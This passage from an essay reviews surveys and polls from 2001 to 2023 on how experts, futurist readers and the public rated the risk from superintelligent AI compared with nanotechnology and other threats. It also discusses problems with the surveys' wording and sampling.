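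Profession made little difference to which threat respondents chose. In 2012, 14.4 per cent of those who worked in computing chose unfriendly AI, compared with 13.5 per cent of all respondents. More of the computing workers, 23.7 per cent, chose engineered pandemics. Few respondents in either year worked on AI (only 43 in 2011). Alexander Kruel, a Less Wrong contributor, questioned AI researchers separately.

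The 2012 survey also contained a little evidence about respondents' priorities, as distinct from their probability estimates. Respondents reported giving an average of about $309 a year to the Singularity Institute or the Center for Applied Rationality, a related organisation that taught reasoning skills, compared with $13 to charities working on ageing. At least three-quarters of those who answered had given nothing to the first two organisations, so a small number of large donors must account for almost all of the money. The survey had no matching question about charities that work on pandemics or nuclear weapons.

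### The reader polls of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies

IEET's readers also had a strong interest in future technology, but its polls show that they were not always alarmed about the future. In the summer of 2009 the institute asked them how civilisation would fare by the end of the century. Every positive or neutral answer got more votes than any negative one, according to IEET's *Who, us worry?* (2009).

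A year later the IEET asked its readers how worried they were that humans would become extinct in the next 100 years. Forty per cent thought extinction was perhaps not probable but could not be ruled out, and 21 per cent were very worried. A third of these futurist readers dismissed the idea as rubbish, and fewer than 5 per cent were unsure (IEET, 2010). By comparison, the median participant at Oxford had given extinction a chance of about one in five. The IEET did not ask about causes, so the poll does not show whether the very worried readers had AI in mind.

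A poll from September 2009 shows how easy such results are to misread. Treder, who helped to run the institute, wrote that only 6 per cent of readers agreed that a technological singularity was "certain to occur before the middle of this century", and he took this as a sign of healthy scepticism. A reader then pointed out that the polling software did not measure agreement in this way, and Treder (2009) apologised in *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions*. The percentages showed how popular each statement was relative to the others, not how many readers agreed with it.

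A statement's share of the ticks can differ widely from the share of readers who agree with it. Suppose that 100 readers each tick five statements, and 30 of them tick the one about the singularity. That statement gets 30 of the 500 ticks, or 6 per cent, although 30 per cent of readers agree with it. Treder had also deliberately worded many of the statements to express certainty, so people who thought a singularity was only likely had no reason to tick the box.

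In April 2011 the institute and the magazine *New Scientist* both asked their readers which technology would have the biggest impact on human life in the next 30 years. IEET (2011) reported that 45 per cent of its readers chose synthetic biology, 25 per cent chose nanorobots and 14 per cent chose conscious AI. Among *New Scientist* readers, nanorobots came first with 35 per cent and conscious AI second with 30 per cent.

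This was the institute's only poll to include both AI and nanotechnology, and it was not about danger. The options promoted the technologies. Nanorobots would fight "the medical battles of the future", and the option for conscious AI was titled "Soul mates". A reader who expected AI to kill everyone could register the size of that effect only by choosing "Soul mates". At most, the results show that in 2011 both readerships still thought nanotechnology might transform their lives within decades, at a time when Less Wrong readers had almost stopped naming it as the most likely catastrophe.

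### Later estimates by people who study the risk

Later specialists have mostly given higher estimates of the risk from AI than the Oxford participants did, though they were usually answering a different question. In 2020 Ord, who had taken part in the 2008 conference, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 at about 10 per cent. "Unaligned" means much the same as Yudkowsky's "unfriendly". Ord's estimate is double the Oxford median, but it covers an extra 20 years and includes futures in which people survive but never achieve most of what they could have.

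In May 2021, a staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, wrote to about 117 researchers working on AI risk at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The 44 who replied gave a median of 30 per cent and a mean of about 40 per cent. When the question gave a lack of technical safety research as the cause instead, the median was 20 per cent.

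The other survey had 75 respondents from an overlapping set of organisations. Their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was only 10 per cent, and the mean was 23 per cent, even though the survey's broader definition included people misusing AI. The median for a catastrophe within the next 50 years was 5 per cent.

Part of the gap may come from how people gave their answers. Respondents to the May survey could type in any number, while those in the other survey chose from a list with fourteen options below 10 per cent and only two above 90, which may have made low answers seem normal. The groups also differed. At least five of the 44 people in the May survey worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and their mean answer was 80 per cent. The mean for respondents from OpenAI was about 21 per cent. One person in the survey answered 2 per cent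 and another 96. Because specialists disagree so much, the median depends heavily on whom the organiser invites.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on a repeated survey of AI researchers reports the same sensitivity to wording. The survey asks similar questions in several ways because earlier rounds showed that seemingly unimportant changes in framing affect the answers. The Oxford participants saw each question in only one form.

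Opinion surveys are one of several methods for quantifying these risks. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) reviewed the methods behind 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard. They judged each method by its rigour, handling of uncertainty, usefulness for policy and accessibility to researchers with few resources. Baum, responding to an earlier version of their review, concluded that better analyses would need large investments. He wanted researchers to design them around decisions people actually have to make.

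Researchers can't estimate the risk of extinction in the usual way, by counting how often it has happened. Global catastrophes are rare and the worst have never happened, as Baum noted in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, a summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Researchers can still count smaller pandemics, wars and asteroid impacts and extrapolate from them. In 2008 there were no comparable smaller events for superintelligent AI or molecular weapons, the two causes that the Oxford participants ranked highest.

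The 2020 and 2021 estimates were based on little more evidence than the earlier ones. They came before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the far more capable systems that followed, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would answer now. The rise from 5 per cent to 10 or 30 per cent also does not by itself show that specialists had become more worried. Between 2008 and 2021, the outcome being estimated widened from extinction to any drastic loss, the deadline moved or disappeared, and the respondents changed from astronomers, disarmament experts and philosophers at a conference to people who worked on AI risk full time.

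## What AI researchers said about the danger

Few of the people who answered the Oxford and Less Wrong surveys worked on AI. From 2006 onwards, several organisers put similar questions to people who did, and many of those researchers were much less worried. Their answers are easy to misread as one verdict, because a researcher could be unworried for any of three reasons:

- Human-level AI is far off.
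- An intelligence explosion is unlikely, even once AI reaches the human level.
- The danger does not merit work now.

These beliefs don't depend on one another. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2100 but thinks it will take sixty years to work out the mathematics of safe goals should want the work to begin by 2040. Someone who doubts there will be an intelligence explosion may still worry about AI that improves slowly and falls into the wrong hands. And someone who expects a dangerous machine within decades may think it is too early for useful research, because nobody knows how the machine will work.

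### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Margaret Boden, Oren Etzioni and Thomas Dietterich. Nineteen of them met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February 2009, after several months of discussion by email and telephone.

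The association asked the panel to consider when AI might match or surpass human abilities, and to respond to concerns that people could lose control of it. The request mentioned Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity, so the members knew that these concerns did not come only from films. But Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom were not on the panel.

Horvitz and Selman published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, in August 2009. The panel's members were on the whole sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. One of its three groups, which studied the pace and control of AI, wanted scientists to tell the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turn attention to problems that people could act on sooner.

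Horvitz and Selman gave little of the reasoning behind this scepticism. They came closest when they compared their meeting with the one molecular biologists held at Asilomar in 1975. The biologists met during a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, while their field was moving very fast. AI had progressed steadily, at a pace its researchers openly called somewhat disappointing. That pace is a reason to think human-level AI is far off, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen afterwards, since Yudkowsky argued that slow progress by researchers could still end in a sudden jump.

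The panel's members agreed that research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, because it would reduce unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better, distinguish its possible forms and work out how likely each was. The Singularity Institute was asking for much the same kind of research, but with far more urgency.

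Most of the report's practical proposals concerned nearer problems:

- Researchers could use AI to protect people's privacy as well as to personalise services.
- Systems should be able to explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, and hand control back to people smoothly.
- Criminals or hostile governments might build malware that studied a person or organisation for a long time and then did costly damage in secret. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such case but wanted defences in advance.
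- Lawyers would have to decide who was liable when an autonomous system made a costly and unforeseen decision, for example about medical treatment or the targeting of weapons.
- Machines might appear to care about people without having any feelings.

The panel was choosing among the possible problems of AI and did not compare AI with nuclear war, pandemics or nanotechnology, so its report does not show where its members would have put AI on Bostrom's list.

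The word "overall" also covered some disagreement. *The Singularity* (2009), a post on a blog about computational complexity, describes a conversation with David McAllester, who chaired the group on pace and control, about his own views. He would not commit to a date, but he thought machines could surpass human thinking within a couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually. He expected that people would first converse easily with computers, and that an "AI chain reaction" would follow, in which a computer builds a better version of itself and the process repeats. He therefore expected something very like an intelligence explosion, although the group he chaired wanted to reassure the public. Horvitz and Selman reported no vote, so their summary does not show how many members agreed with him.

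### The headline and Hibbard's reply

In late July 2009, shortly before the interim report, the *New York Times* covered the panel on its front page under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". *The Singularity*, whose author knew several panel members, described the article as a bit like bad science fiction. He did not expect a singularity, because he believed that human self-awareness and reasoning were beyond any machine.

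Most of the panel doubted superintelligence and wanted the public to worry less about it, although the headline suggested that leading researchers feared it. Some members thought non-experts already felt a sense of urgency, which they connected with Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name.

Hibbard, whose plan for machines that value human happiness Yudkowsky had criticised, thought the panel was too reassuring. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, Hibbard (2010) accepted that people might well keep control of intelligent machines. But he expected machines much more intelligent than people to arrive within the lifetimes of children already born, and to serve their owners, who might not act in everyone's interests. He listed mass unemployment, loss of privacy, unstable financial markets and robot armies that keep dictators in power as dangers.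 He also thought that if people could buy larger artificial brains, the rich could use their greater intelligence to become richer still, and nobody born poor could catch up.

His reply points to a gap in the interim report, which treated "radical outcomes" as mostly a matter of losing control. Even if a researcher is right that machines will stay obedient, those machines could still be dangerous.

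### The 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In March 2009, a month after the Asilomar meeting, people trying to build it gathered in Washington for the AGI-09 conference. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reported a survey of 21 participants. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students. The others included research leaders at independent organisations and technology companies, two corporate researchers and a patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

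The survey asked when AI would achieve four milestones: passing the Turing test by seeming human in conversation, doing the schoolwork of an eight- or nine-year-old, doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpassing human intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median participant gave AI a 10 per cent chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. When some participants asked what kind of Turing test this meant, the organisers told them to think of an hour's conversation, since a simple chatbot might pass a five-minute one.

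Participants were also asked to imagine $100 billion a year of extra funding, though a typing error made it $1 billion on some forms. With the extra money, their predictions were only a few years earlier. Some thought so much money would slow the work down, because scholars would turn to administration. They stood to gain from the funding, so they had little reason to say this unless they believed it.

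The survey asked participants to estimate the chance of a bad outcome for humanity in three cases, where the first AGI able to pass the Turing test was built by an open-source project, the United States military or a for-profit company. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) wrote in a magazine summary, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, that opinions "diverged wildly". Four of the 21 participants put the chance above 60 per cent whoever built the machine. Only four gave the same figure for all three developers, so most thought that the developer mattered, but they did not agree on which would be safest. Several worried mainly about the AGI itself, and others about the people who would control it.

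These figures cannot be compared directly with the Oxford survey's 5 per cent for extinction, because a bad outcome for humanity could fall far short of extinction and the estimates assume that the machine exists. They do show that researchers who believed in human-level AI were not necessarily confident that it would be safe. Many in this group were trying to build it, yet roughly a fifth thought it would more likely than not turn out badly.

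### Alexander Kruel's questionnaire

Kruel, the Less Wrong contributor, began emailing AI researchers in 2011 to ask about the dangers of AI, and AI Impacts counts 37 people he interviewed. His fifth question was whether possible risks from AI "outweigh other possible existential risks", with advanced nanotechnology as the example. The table gives the answers of the seven named experts in his first two instalments, and their answers to another question about the chance of human extinction from badly made AI.

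| Expert | Does AI outweigh other risks? | Dangers named as greater or more likely | Chance of extinction from badly made AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandon Rohrer | No direct answer | New variants of existing viruses and bacteria | Below 1% |
| Tim Finin | No | None named | 0.1% |
| Pat Hayes | No | Global warming, as a threat to civilisation | Zero |
| Nils Nilsson | No, in effect | Nuclear terrorism, then environmental problems | 0.01% this century |
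| David Plaisted | No direct answer | Nuclear or biological weapons, natural disasters | No figure |
| Peter Bentley | No | None named | "Extremely unlikely" |
| Hector Levesque | No | Climate problems, microbiology | "Low" |

None of the seven ranked AI or nanotechnology first, although the question mentioned nanotechnology. Hayes thought nanotechnology could make far-reaching changes to the physical environment and that AI posed no such threat. Nilsson said he did not know enough about nanotechnology to judge.

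The researchers' reasons differed much more than their answers. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2050 machines would do about 80 per cent of human jobs at least as well as people. He gave a 90 per cent chance that, this century, a human-level machine would improve itself to a superhuman level within five years. He therefore did not believe that human-level AI was very far off or that rapid self-improvement was unlikely. He still rated the danger as low, but wanted a little more work on friendliness immediately and much more as AGI came closer.

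Several Less Wrong readers found this combination odd. If Nilsson's 90 per cent and 0.01 per cent both refer to this century, he must have thought that a self-improved machine had only about one chance in 9,000 of killing everyone. One reader suggested that machines built to do jobs would try to fill orders for paperclips, rather than make as many paperclips as possible. Nilsson's support for early work is easier to explain, because with seven billion people alive, a 0.01 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 700,000 expected deaths. That is enough to justify some research, even if terrorism deserves more.

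Plaisted said the problems of AI seemed so difficult that he was not worried for now, but he wanted some kind of ethical system built into robots and thought awareness of the risks was probably too low. Levesque thought a human-level machine had a good chance of improving itself quickly. However, he thought other dangers were so much more likely to kill everyone that surviving AI would be comparatively easy for people who had survived those. Bentley called the discussion a little silly and wished the field were on track to build something as clever as a frog.

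Hayes was the most dismissive about self-improvement. He said that a machine that learns, like a person who learns, becomes better informed but no more intelligent. An expert who asked Kruel for anonymity argued that many people had worked on AI for a long time without building a machine as intelligent as themselves, so a machine with human-level intelligence might do no better. This is a good argument against assuming that one such machine could transform itself overnight, but it is weaker if there are thousands of copies of the machine, all working faster than any person.

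Some of the experts were answering a different argument from the one Yudkowsky and Omohundro had made. Hayes saw no reason why a machine should have any emotional attitude to people, friendly or not, and Bentley thought that any truly intelligent computer would be friendly. Neither reply addresses Omohundro's point about resources. Hayes came closer when he imagined a system with no ambitions that only answers questions, since such a system might not have the drives at all. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, William Uther said that the problems would be less like *The Terminator* and more like the sorcerer's apprentice. He found this less worrying because the AI would not be trying to hurt anyone, although the broom in that story causes a flood by doing exactly what the apprentice told it to.

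### Readers and the meaning of "outweigh"

At a reader's suggestion, Kruel put an early version of the questions to Less Wrong's readers in a post called *Survey*. Twelve respondents gave a usable answer on whether AI outweighed other existential risks: four said yes, five said no and three did not know. The sample is far too small to represent the site's readers, but the respondents disagreed more than one might expect on a forum that Yudkowsky had helped to create.

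One reader answered most of the questions by asking for definitions, including "define 'outweigh'". The word could refer to probability, severity or priority, and people chose among these meanings without saying so. A reader who said yes did so mainly because few other dangers could thoroughly smash civilisation, which is a point about severity. Another said no because other risks, including nanotechnology, were more likely, but added that a friendly AI could manage the risks from nanotechnology. That reader might well have made friendly AI the first priority for work. One of the undecided compared the question to asking whether a bear is more dangerous than a tiger.

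Someone in the discussion then proposed asking which existential risk would do the most damage to the respondent's own long-term goals if nobody did anything to reduce it. Kruel sent the experts this wording to explain the original question. It resolved one ambiguity but introduced others. A seventy-year-old and a twenty-year-old have different long-term goals, and the risk that would be worst if nobody did anything may be one that governments already spend heavily to reduce. The later questions in *Interview series on risks from AI* asked only about AI, without comparing it with other threats.

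### Who answered and who did not

Survey answers differed depending on who was asked. In 2006 organisers polled academics at AI@50, a conference marking fifty years of the field. Most did not work on AGI. Forty-one per cent said computers would take more than 50 years to be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said they never would. In 2007 the futurist Bruce Klein ran an online poll, and most of his 888 respondents expected AI to surpass human intelligence within half a century. AI Impacts describes these respondents as "friends" of an unspecified kind.

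Goertzel and colleagues concluded that these two polls and their own all suggested that significant numbers of informed people expected human-level AI by around the middle of the century. At most 18 per cent of those polled at AI@50 could have held that view. People who attend a conference on building AGI usually already believe it can be built, and AI Impacts warned that they were probably highly selected for optimism about when it would arrive.

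Enthusiasts who expect powerful AI sooner may be more or less worried about it than other researchers. An earlier arrival raises the risk this century, but enthusiasts may also trust their own designs. The AAAI panel leaned toward later dates because its members were established researchers who had learned to be modest about their field's progress. Nobody asked both groups the same question, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference between their answers came from the wording.

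A more ordinary problem with Kruel's method was that busy people ignored him. He wrote first to Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, who never replied. Some people replied but declined to answer the questions. One thought that speculation about AI was a waste of time and best left to science-fiction writers, and another said that an employer's rules forbade answering. The first was plainly a sceptic, but a count of completed questionnaires would leave out that opinion.

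Readers of the interviews suspected that some of the researchers who answered had chosen their words for an outside audience. One reader compared Kruel's email to a journalist's call, saying that a researcher who would discuss the risk openly at a professional conference might tell a journalist not to worry, show off a dancing robot and hope for more funding. Another feared that loaded questions from a stranger would make researchers less willing to listen to serious arguments later.

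### Müller and Bostrom's survey and the dispute of 2016

Between 2012 and 2014, the philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom approached about 550 people in several groups with some claim to expertise. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, those in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at around 20 per cent, while technical AI researchers put it at around 7 per cent.

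Bostrom used the results in his book *Superintelligence*. In 2016 Etzioni, who had been a member of the AAAI panel, attacked this use of them in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". In his own survey of AI researchers, 67.5 per cent thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away. Etzioni regarded that as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that these researchers did not see a threat.

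In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that Etzioni had asked only about timing. They pointed out that Russell, one of the best-known people warning about the danger, had himself answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's method counted him among the unconcerned. Bostrom would have been counted the same way, since he thought the dates in his own surveys left too little room for late arrival. Dafoe and Russell added that most experts also expect the worst of climate change to be more than 25 years away, and nobody takes this as a reason to ignore it.

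Dafoe and Russell were right about the main point. Etzioni used evidence that superintelligence was not close to support a claim about whether it was dangerous. Only 7.5 per cent of the experts expected it within 25 years, and about a quarter did not expect it at all. Dafoe and Russell remarked that the same data could even have supported a headline that three-quarters of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

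Their own statistic also needs careful reading, because it combines two outcomes. They reported that more than half of the most-cited AI researchers who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be either "on balance bad" or an existential catastrophe. A researcher who gave 10 per cent to the milder outcome and 5 per cent to catastrophe would be part of that majority, but would also help keep the technical researchers' average for catastrophe down at 7 per cent. Both figures can be accurate, and each side in the dispute could cite the one it preferred.

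Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said scientists should judge claims about the risk by data. But he did not explain how a question about dates could measure the risk.

### Later surveys and their critics

AI Impacts has since run the largest surveys of AI researchers. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at leading conferences and in leading journals, and 2,778 took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of the respondents put the probability at 5 per cent or more that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Newspapers reported this as a 5 per cent chance, in researchers' view, that AI would wipe out humanity. The median estimate for extinction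 at Oxford in 2008 was also 5 per cent, but the 2023 question included outcomes in which people survive.

Dietterich, another member of the AAAI panel, declined an invitation to take part. He complained that some questions required respondents to assume that someone would eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts, and that almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. His warning is fair, but such questions can still be useful, just as an engineer can sensibly ask what would happen if a dam broke without claiming that it will.

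Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey but later regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI was supposed to cause extinction or what the imagined system could do. His objection is the hardest to answer, because respondents could give the same figure for different reasons, as they could in the Oxford survey.

Other critics questioned who had taken part. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on ethics and AI, and suspected that junior researchers, who get less email, were more likely to reply. Some pointed to AI Impacts' funding from groups in the effective altruism movement. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was worth having at least one survey on whether AI researchers think the risk is a concern, and that she had written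 one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction.

Missing replies could have a very large effect. Suppose all 2,778 respondents answered the question, and half of them, 1,389, gave 5 per cent or more. The true share of the 20,000 people on the list would be about 7 per cent if everyone else would have given less, and about 93 per cent if everyone else would have given 5 per cent or more. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone cannot show where the true share falls between them.

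Opinions about timing have also changed quickly. AI Impacts reports that the median respondent to its 2022 survey saw an even chance of human-level AI by 2060. A year later, the median was 2047. Because estimates can shift that much in a year, the 2023 answers are a poor substitute for a new survey in 2026.

Later writing by the panel's members also complicates the picture of a dismissive profession. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced a planned century of studies on the effects of AI back to the 2008–09 panel. In *Now, Later, and Lasting*, Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), including two other former panel members, Sheila McIlraith and Peter Stone, noted a growing divide in the field between people who study short-term effects and people who study long-term ones, and called both critically important. In March 2025 the AAAI published a new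 presidential panel report on 17 topics in AI research. According to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025), the first video discussion that followed was about AGI.

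## What the general public knew and feared

The Oxford conference, Less Wrong and the AAAI panel all drew people already interested in the future of technology. It is harder to say how everyone else would have ranked superintelligent AI against nanotechnology in the late 2000s. The main national polls covered only nanotechnology, and no known representative poll from 2005 to 2010 compared the two as causes of human extinction. Researchers have to infer the public's view from poll questions about nanotechnology at the time and about AI in later years.

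The closest thing to a survey question about both AI and nanotechnology came in 2001, when William Bainbridge surveyed 3,909 volunteers over the internet. He asked whether they agreed with a statement from Bill Joy's article in *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology "are threatening to make humans an endangered species". Fewer than one in ten agreed, according to Flagg's *Nanotechnology and the Public* (2005), a review of 20 studies for a network of American science museums.

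The 2001 online survey is weak evidence that Joy had frightened few people. Its volunteers probably liked technology more than most people did. The sentence respondents were asked about also combined three technologies, so someone who feared only robots couldn't say so. And it was in the present tense, so someone who expected the danger in fifty years could reasonably disagree with it.

### Which risks of nanotechnology people wanted to avoid

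In 2004 Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie of North Carolina State University conducted the first representative national telephone survey of Americans about nanotechnology, with 1,536 respondents. About 80 per cent had heard little or nothing about it, so the interviewers gave them a definition. Respondents also had to choose which of five risks was most important to avoid. The Foresight Institute's *U.S. Public Sensible About Nanotechnology* (2004) gives the results, which add up to 101 per cent because of rounding.

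| Most important risk to avoid | Share of respondents |
|---|---:|
| Loss of privacy through surveillance | 32% |
| A nanotechnology arms race | 24% |
| Nanoparticles accumulating inside people | 19% |
| Economic disruption and job losses | 14% |
| Uncontrollable spread of self-replicating nanobots | 12% |

About 184 people, or 12 per cent, put self-replicating machines first. Random choices would have given each risk about 20 per cent, so the low figure probably reflects a real preference. But the other 88 per cent didn't necessarily think grey goo was impossible. "Most important to avoid" is as ambiguous as "outweigh" was in Kruel's questionnaire, and someone who thought runaway machines would be by far the worst of the five risks might still have chosen surveillance because it seemed much more likely.

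Twice as many people chose an arms race, which Treder and Phoenix also put ahead of accidents. Christine Peterson, the Foresight Institute's president, was delighted. She said the institute had always argued that deliberate abuse was a far bigger issue than nanobots running amok, and that the message had clearly come through. But most of the public had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, so people probably chose dangers they already knew from elsewhere. In focus groups that Flagg reviewed, privacy was the main worry people raised unprompted, and Americans connected it with the Patriot Act, the 2001 law that widened the government's surveillance powers.

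Dietram Scheufele and Bruce Lewenstein surveyed 706 American adults in the same year and got a similar result with a different method. They asked people whether they agreed with a statement about each risk, rather than asking them to choose between the risks. Sixty per cent agreed that nanotechnology might reduce personal privacy through tiny surveillance devices, while the uncontrollable spread of nano-robots drew the least agreement of the four risks. Runaway machines came last with both methods, so people probably found them the least pressing of the dangers listed.

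### Grey goo in the press

By then grey goo had reached novels and newspapers. Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey* (2002) features swarms of self-replicating machines. According to the NISE Network's *Public Perception*, researchers, officials and investors feared that such nightmares about runaway technology might reduce public support for nanotechnology. The network, for which Flagg wrote her review, treated this "nanophobia" as a distraction that hid more sober concerns about health, privacy and the environment.

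Polls showed little public fear of nanotechnology. When Cobb and Macoubrie released their survey results in July 2004, The Washington Times (2004) called it surprising that most Americans still had a positive view of the technology, and remarked that few feared self-replicating swarms. The newspaper reported that 80 per cent of respondents were not worried and about 70 per cent were hopeful. Flagg gives different figures from the same survey, with 74 per cent not worried and 83 per cent hopeful.

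Flagg added that researchers had not yet found that fiction about nanotechnology influenced the public. They would have struggled to detect such an influence without questioning the same people before and after they read Crichton's book.

In Britain, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering commissioned research on public opinion before they advised the government. Times Higher Education's *UK public opinion survey reveals nanotechnology's small profile* (2004) reports that 29 per cent of the 1,005 people surveyed said they had heard of nanotechnology and 19 per cent could offer a definition, right or wrong. Of the roughly 190 people who offered one, 68 per cent (about 130) thought nanotechnology would make things better and 4 per cent (about eight) thought it would make things worse.

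Eight people are too few to show what frightened the British public. The discussion groups that accompanied the poll are more informative. Scientists explained the technology to the participants, who liked the medical applications but asked about side effects, long-term use and what would happen to discarded materials. They also wondered how the technology would affect jobs and whether it would give governments and companies more control over society. Later that year, the two academies published recommendations on nanoparticles that were closer to the participants' questions about safety than to the plot of *Prey*.

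### The Hart polls of 2006 to 2009

From 2006, the polling firm Peter D. Hart Research Associates surveyed about 1,000 American adults a year for the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which studied nanotechnology's possible effects on health and the environment. The Wilson Center's *Public Awareness of Nano Grows* reported the first results, and Hart Research Associates' *Nanotechnology, Synthetic Biology, & Public Opinion* (2009) gives the full series of results.

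| How much respondents had heard about nanotechnology | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A lot or some | 30% | 27% | 24% | 31% |
| Just a little | 27% | 29% | 26% | 31% |
| Nothing at all | 42% | 42% | 49% | 37% |

In samples of this size, a difference of less than about four percentage points between two years may be due to chance. The top row's fall from 2006 to 2008 and its rise in 2009 were both larger than that, but they cancelled each other out. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology and Synthetic Biology* (2009), Andrew Maynard, the project's chief science adviser, complained that awareness had "barely moved a nanometer" in over four years of polling, although manufacturers were by then selling more than 1,000 products that used nanotechnology. Awareness did not improve much afterwards. IEEE Spectrum's *Public Awareness of Nanotechnology Continues to Dwindle*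 reports that 10 per cent of Americans had heard a lot about nanotechnology in 2006, compared with 5 per cent in a Harris poll of about 2012.

Even these figures overstate how many people knew of the technology that worried Drexler and Bostrom. Hart's interviewers described nanotechnology with examples such as stain-resistant clothing, sunscreen and food containers that kill bacteria. Someone who had heard "some" about it may have known only about products such as golf clubs. The word itself also confused people. In one survey that Flagg reviewed, some thought "nano" was a Spanish word or a name for a grandmother.

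Few Americans had a settled opinion of nanotechnology in August 2008, a month after the Oxford conference. In Peter D. Hart Research Associates' poll that month, *Awareness Of And Attitudes Toward Nanotechnology And Synthetic Biology* (2008), 48 per cent had no view on whether the benefits of nanotechnology would outweigh the risks, 25 per cent thought they would be about equal, 20 per cent expected greater benefits, and 7 per cent expected greater risks. Of the people who had heard nothing at all about nanotechnology, 35 per cent, or about one in six of all adults, still gave a view.

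Hart's interviewers then read out a short statement and asked again. The statement listed medical and environmental benefits, and it mentioned that some nanomaterials might harm people who breathed them in and that invisible monitoring devices might threaten privacy and national security. The share who thought the risks would be greater rose from 7 to 23 per cent, and the share who thought the benefits would be greater rose from 20 to 30 per cent. Among people who had previously heard nothing, the share who thought the risks would be greater rose from 5 to 29 per cent. The statement did not mention machines that could consume the biosphere, and a warning about them might have had a larger effect.

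The Wilson Center's announcement of the 2006 results reports that 35 per cent of Americans thought the risks of nanotechnology would outweigh the benefits and 7 per cent thought they would be about equal. These two figures were probably swapped. Hart's 2008 report found that 7 per cent thought the risks would be greater, and that this share had not changed since 2006.

Hart also asked about synthetic biology, the redesign of living organisms. In 2008, 67 per cent of Americans had heard nothing about it, compared with 49 per cent for nanotechnology, yet more were willing to judge its risks and benefits (66 per cent, compared with 52 for nanotechnology). They seem to have been reacting to the name. When asked what synthetic biology was, a woman in a Baltimore focus group answered "Robots", and 28 per cent of those surveyed said something artificial, fake or unnatural.

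A pollster who asked about superintelligent AI in 2008 would probably have had the same trouble. Nearly everyone would have recognised the idea of a clever machine, but few would have met Yudkowsky's argument. Many would have formed their opinion during the interview, so the result would have depended heavily on how the pollster described the machine.

### AI in a list of 15 global risks

Later pollsters did compare AI with other threats. For a report published in January 2019, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked Americans about 15 global risks, defined as events that could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's population. Each respondent estimated how likely five of these were to happen within ten years and rated how severe each would be. According to GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*, respondents considered harm from AI, along with harm from synthetic biology,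 one of the less likely and less damaging risks. They rated the use of weapons of mass destruction the most severe, at 3.0 out of 4, and on average gave it a 49 per cent chance of happening.

The order of the risks is more informative than the probabilities. Taken literally, the average answers imply that about eight of the 15 disasters would happen within a decade. GovAI suspected that respondents had clustered around the middle option, 40 to 60 per cent.

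Other answers in the same survey suggest more concern about AI. Twelve per cent of respondents expected high-level machine intelligence to be "extremely bad, possibly human extinction", and another 21 per cent expected it to be bad on balance. GovAI suggested that people might fear advanced AI in the long run without expecting harm in the next ten years. But the median respondent gave a 54 per cent chance that high-level machine intelligence would exist within ten years, so this explanation works only if people expected the harm to come well after the machines.

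GovAI contrasted the public's low ranking of AI with Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 Oxford survey and saw a gap between experts and the public that education might help close. Part of the gap comes from the surveys asking about different levels of harm. The Oxford participants also put AI near the bottom when the threshold was a million deaths rather than extinction. GovAI's threshold for its 15 risks was much closer to a million deaths than to extinction, so the public's answers were not so different from the specialists'.

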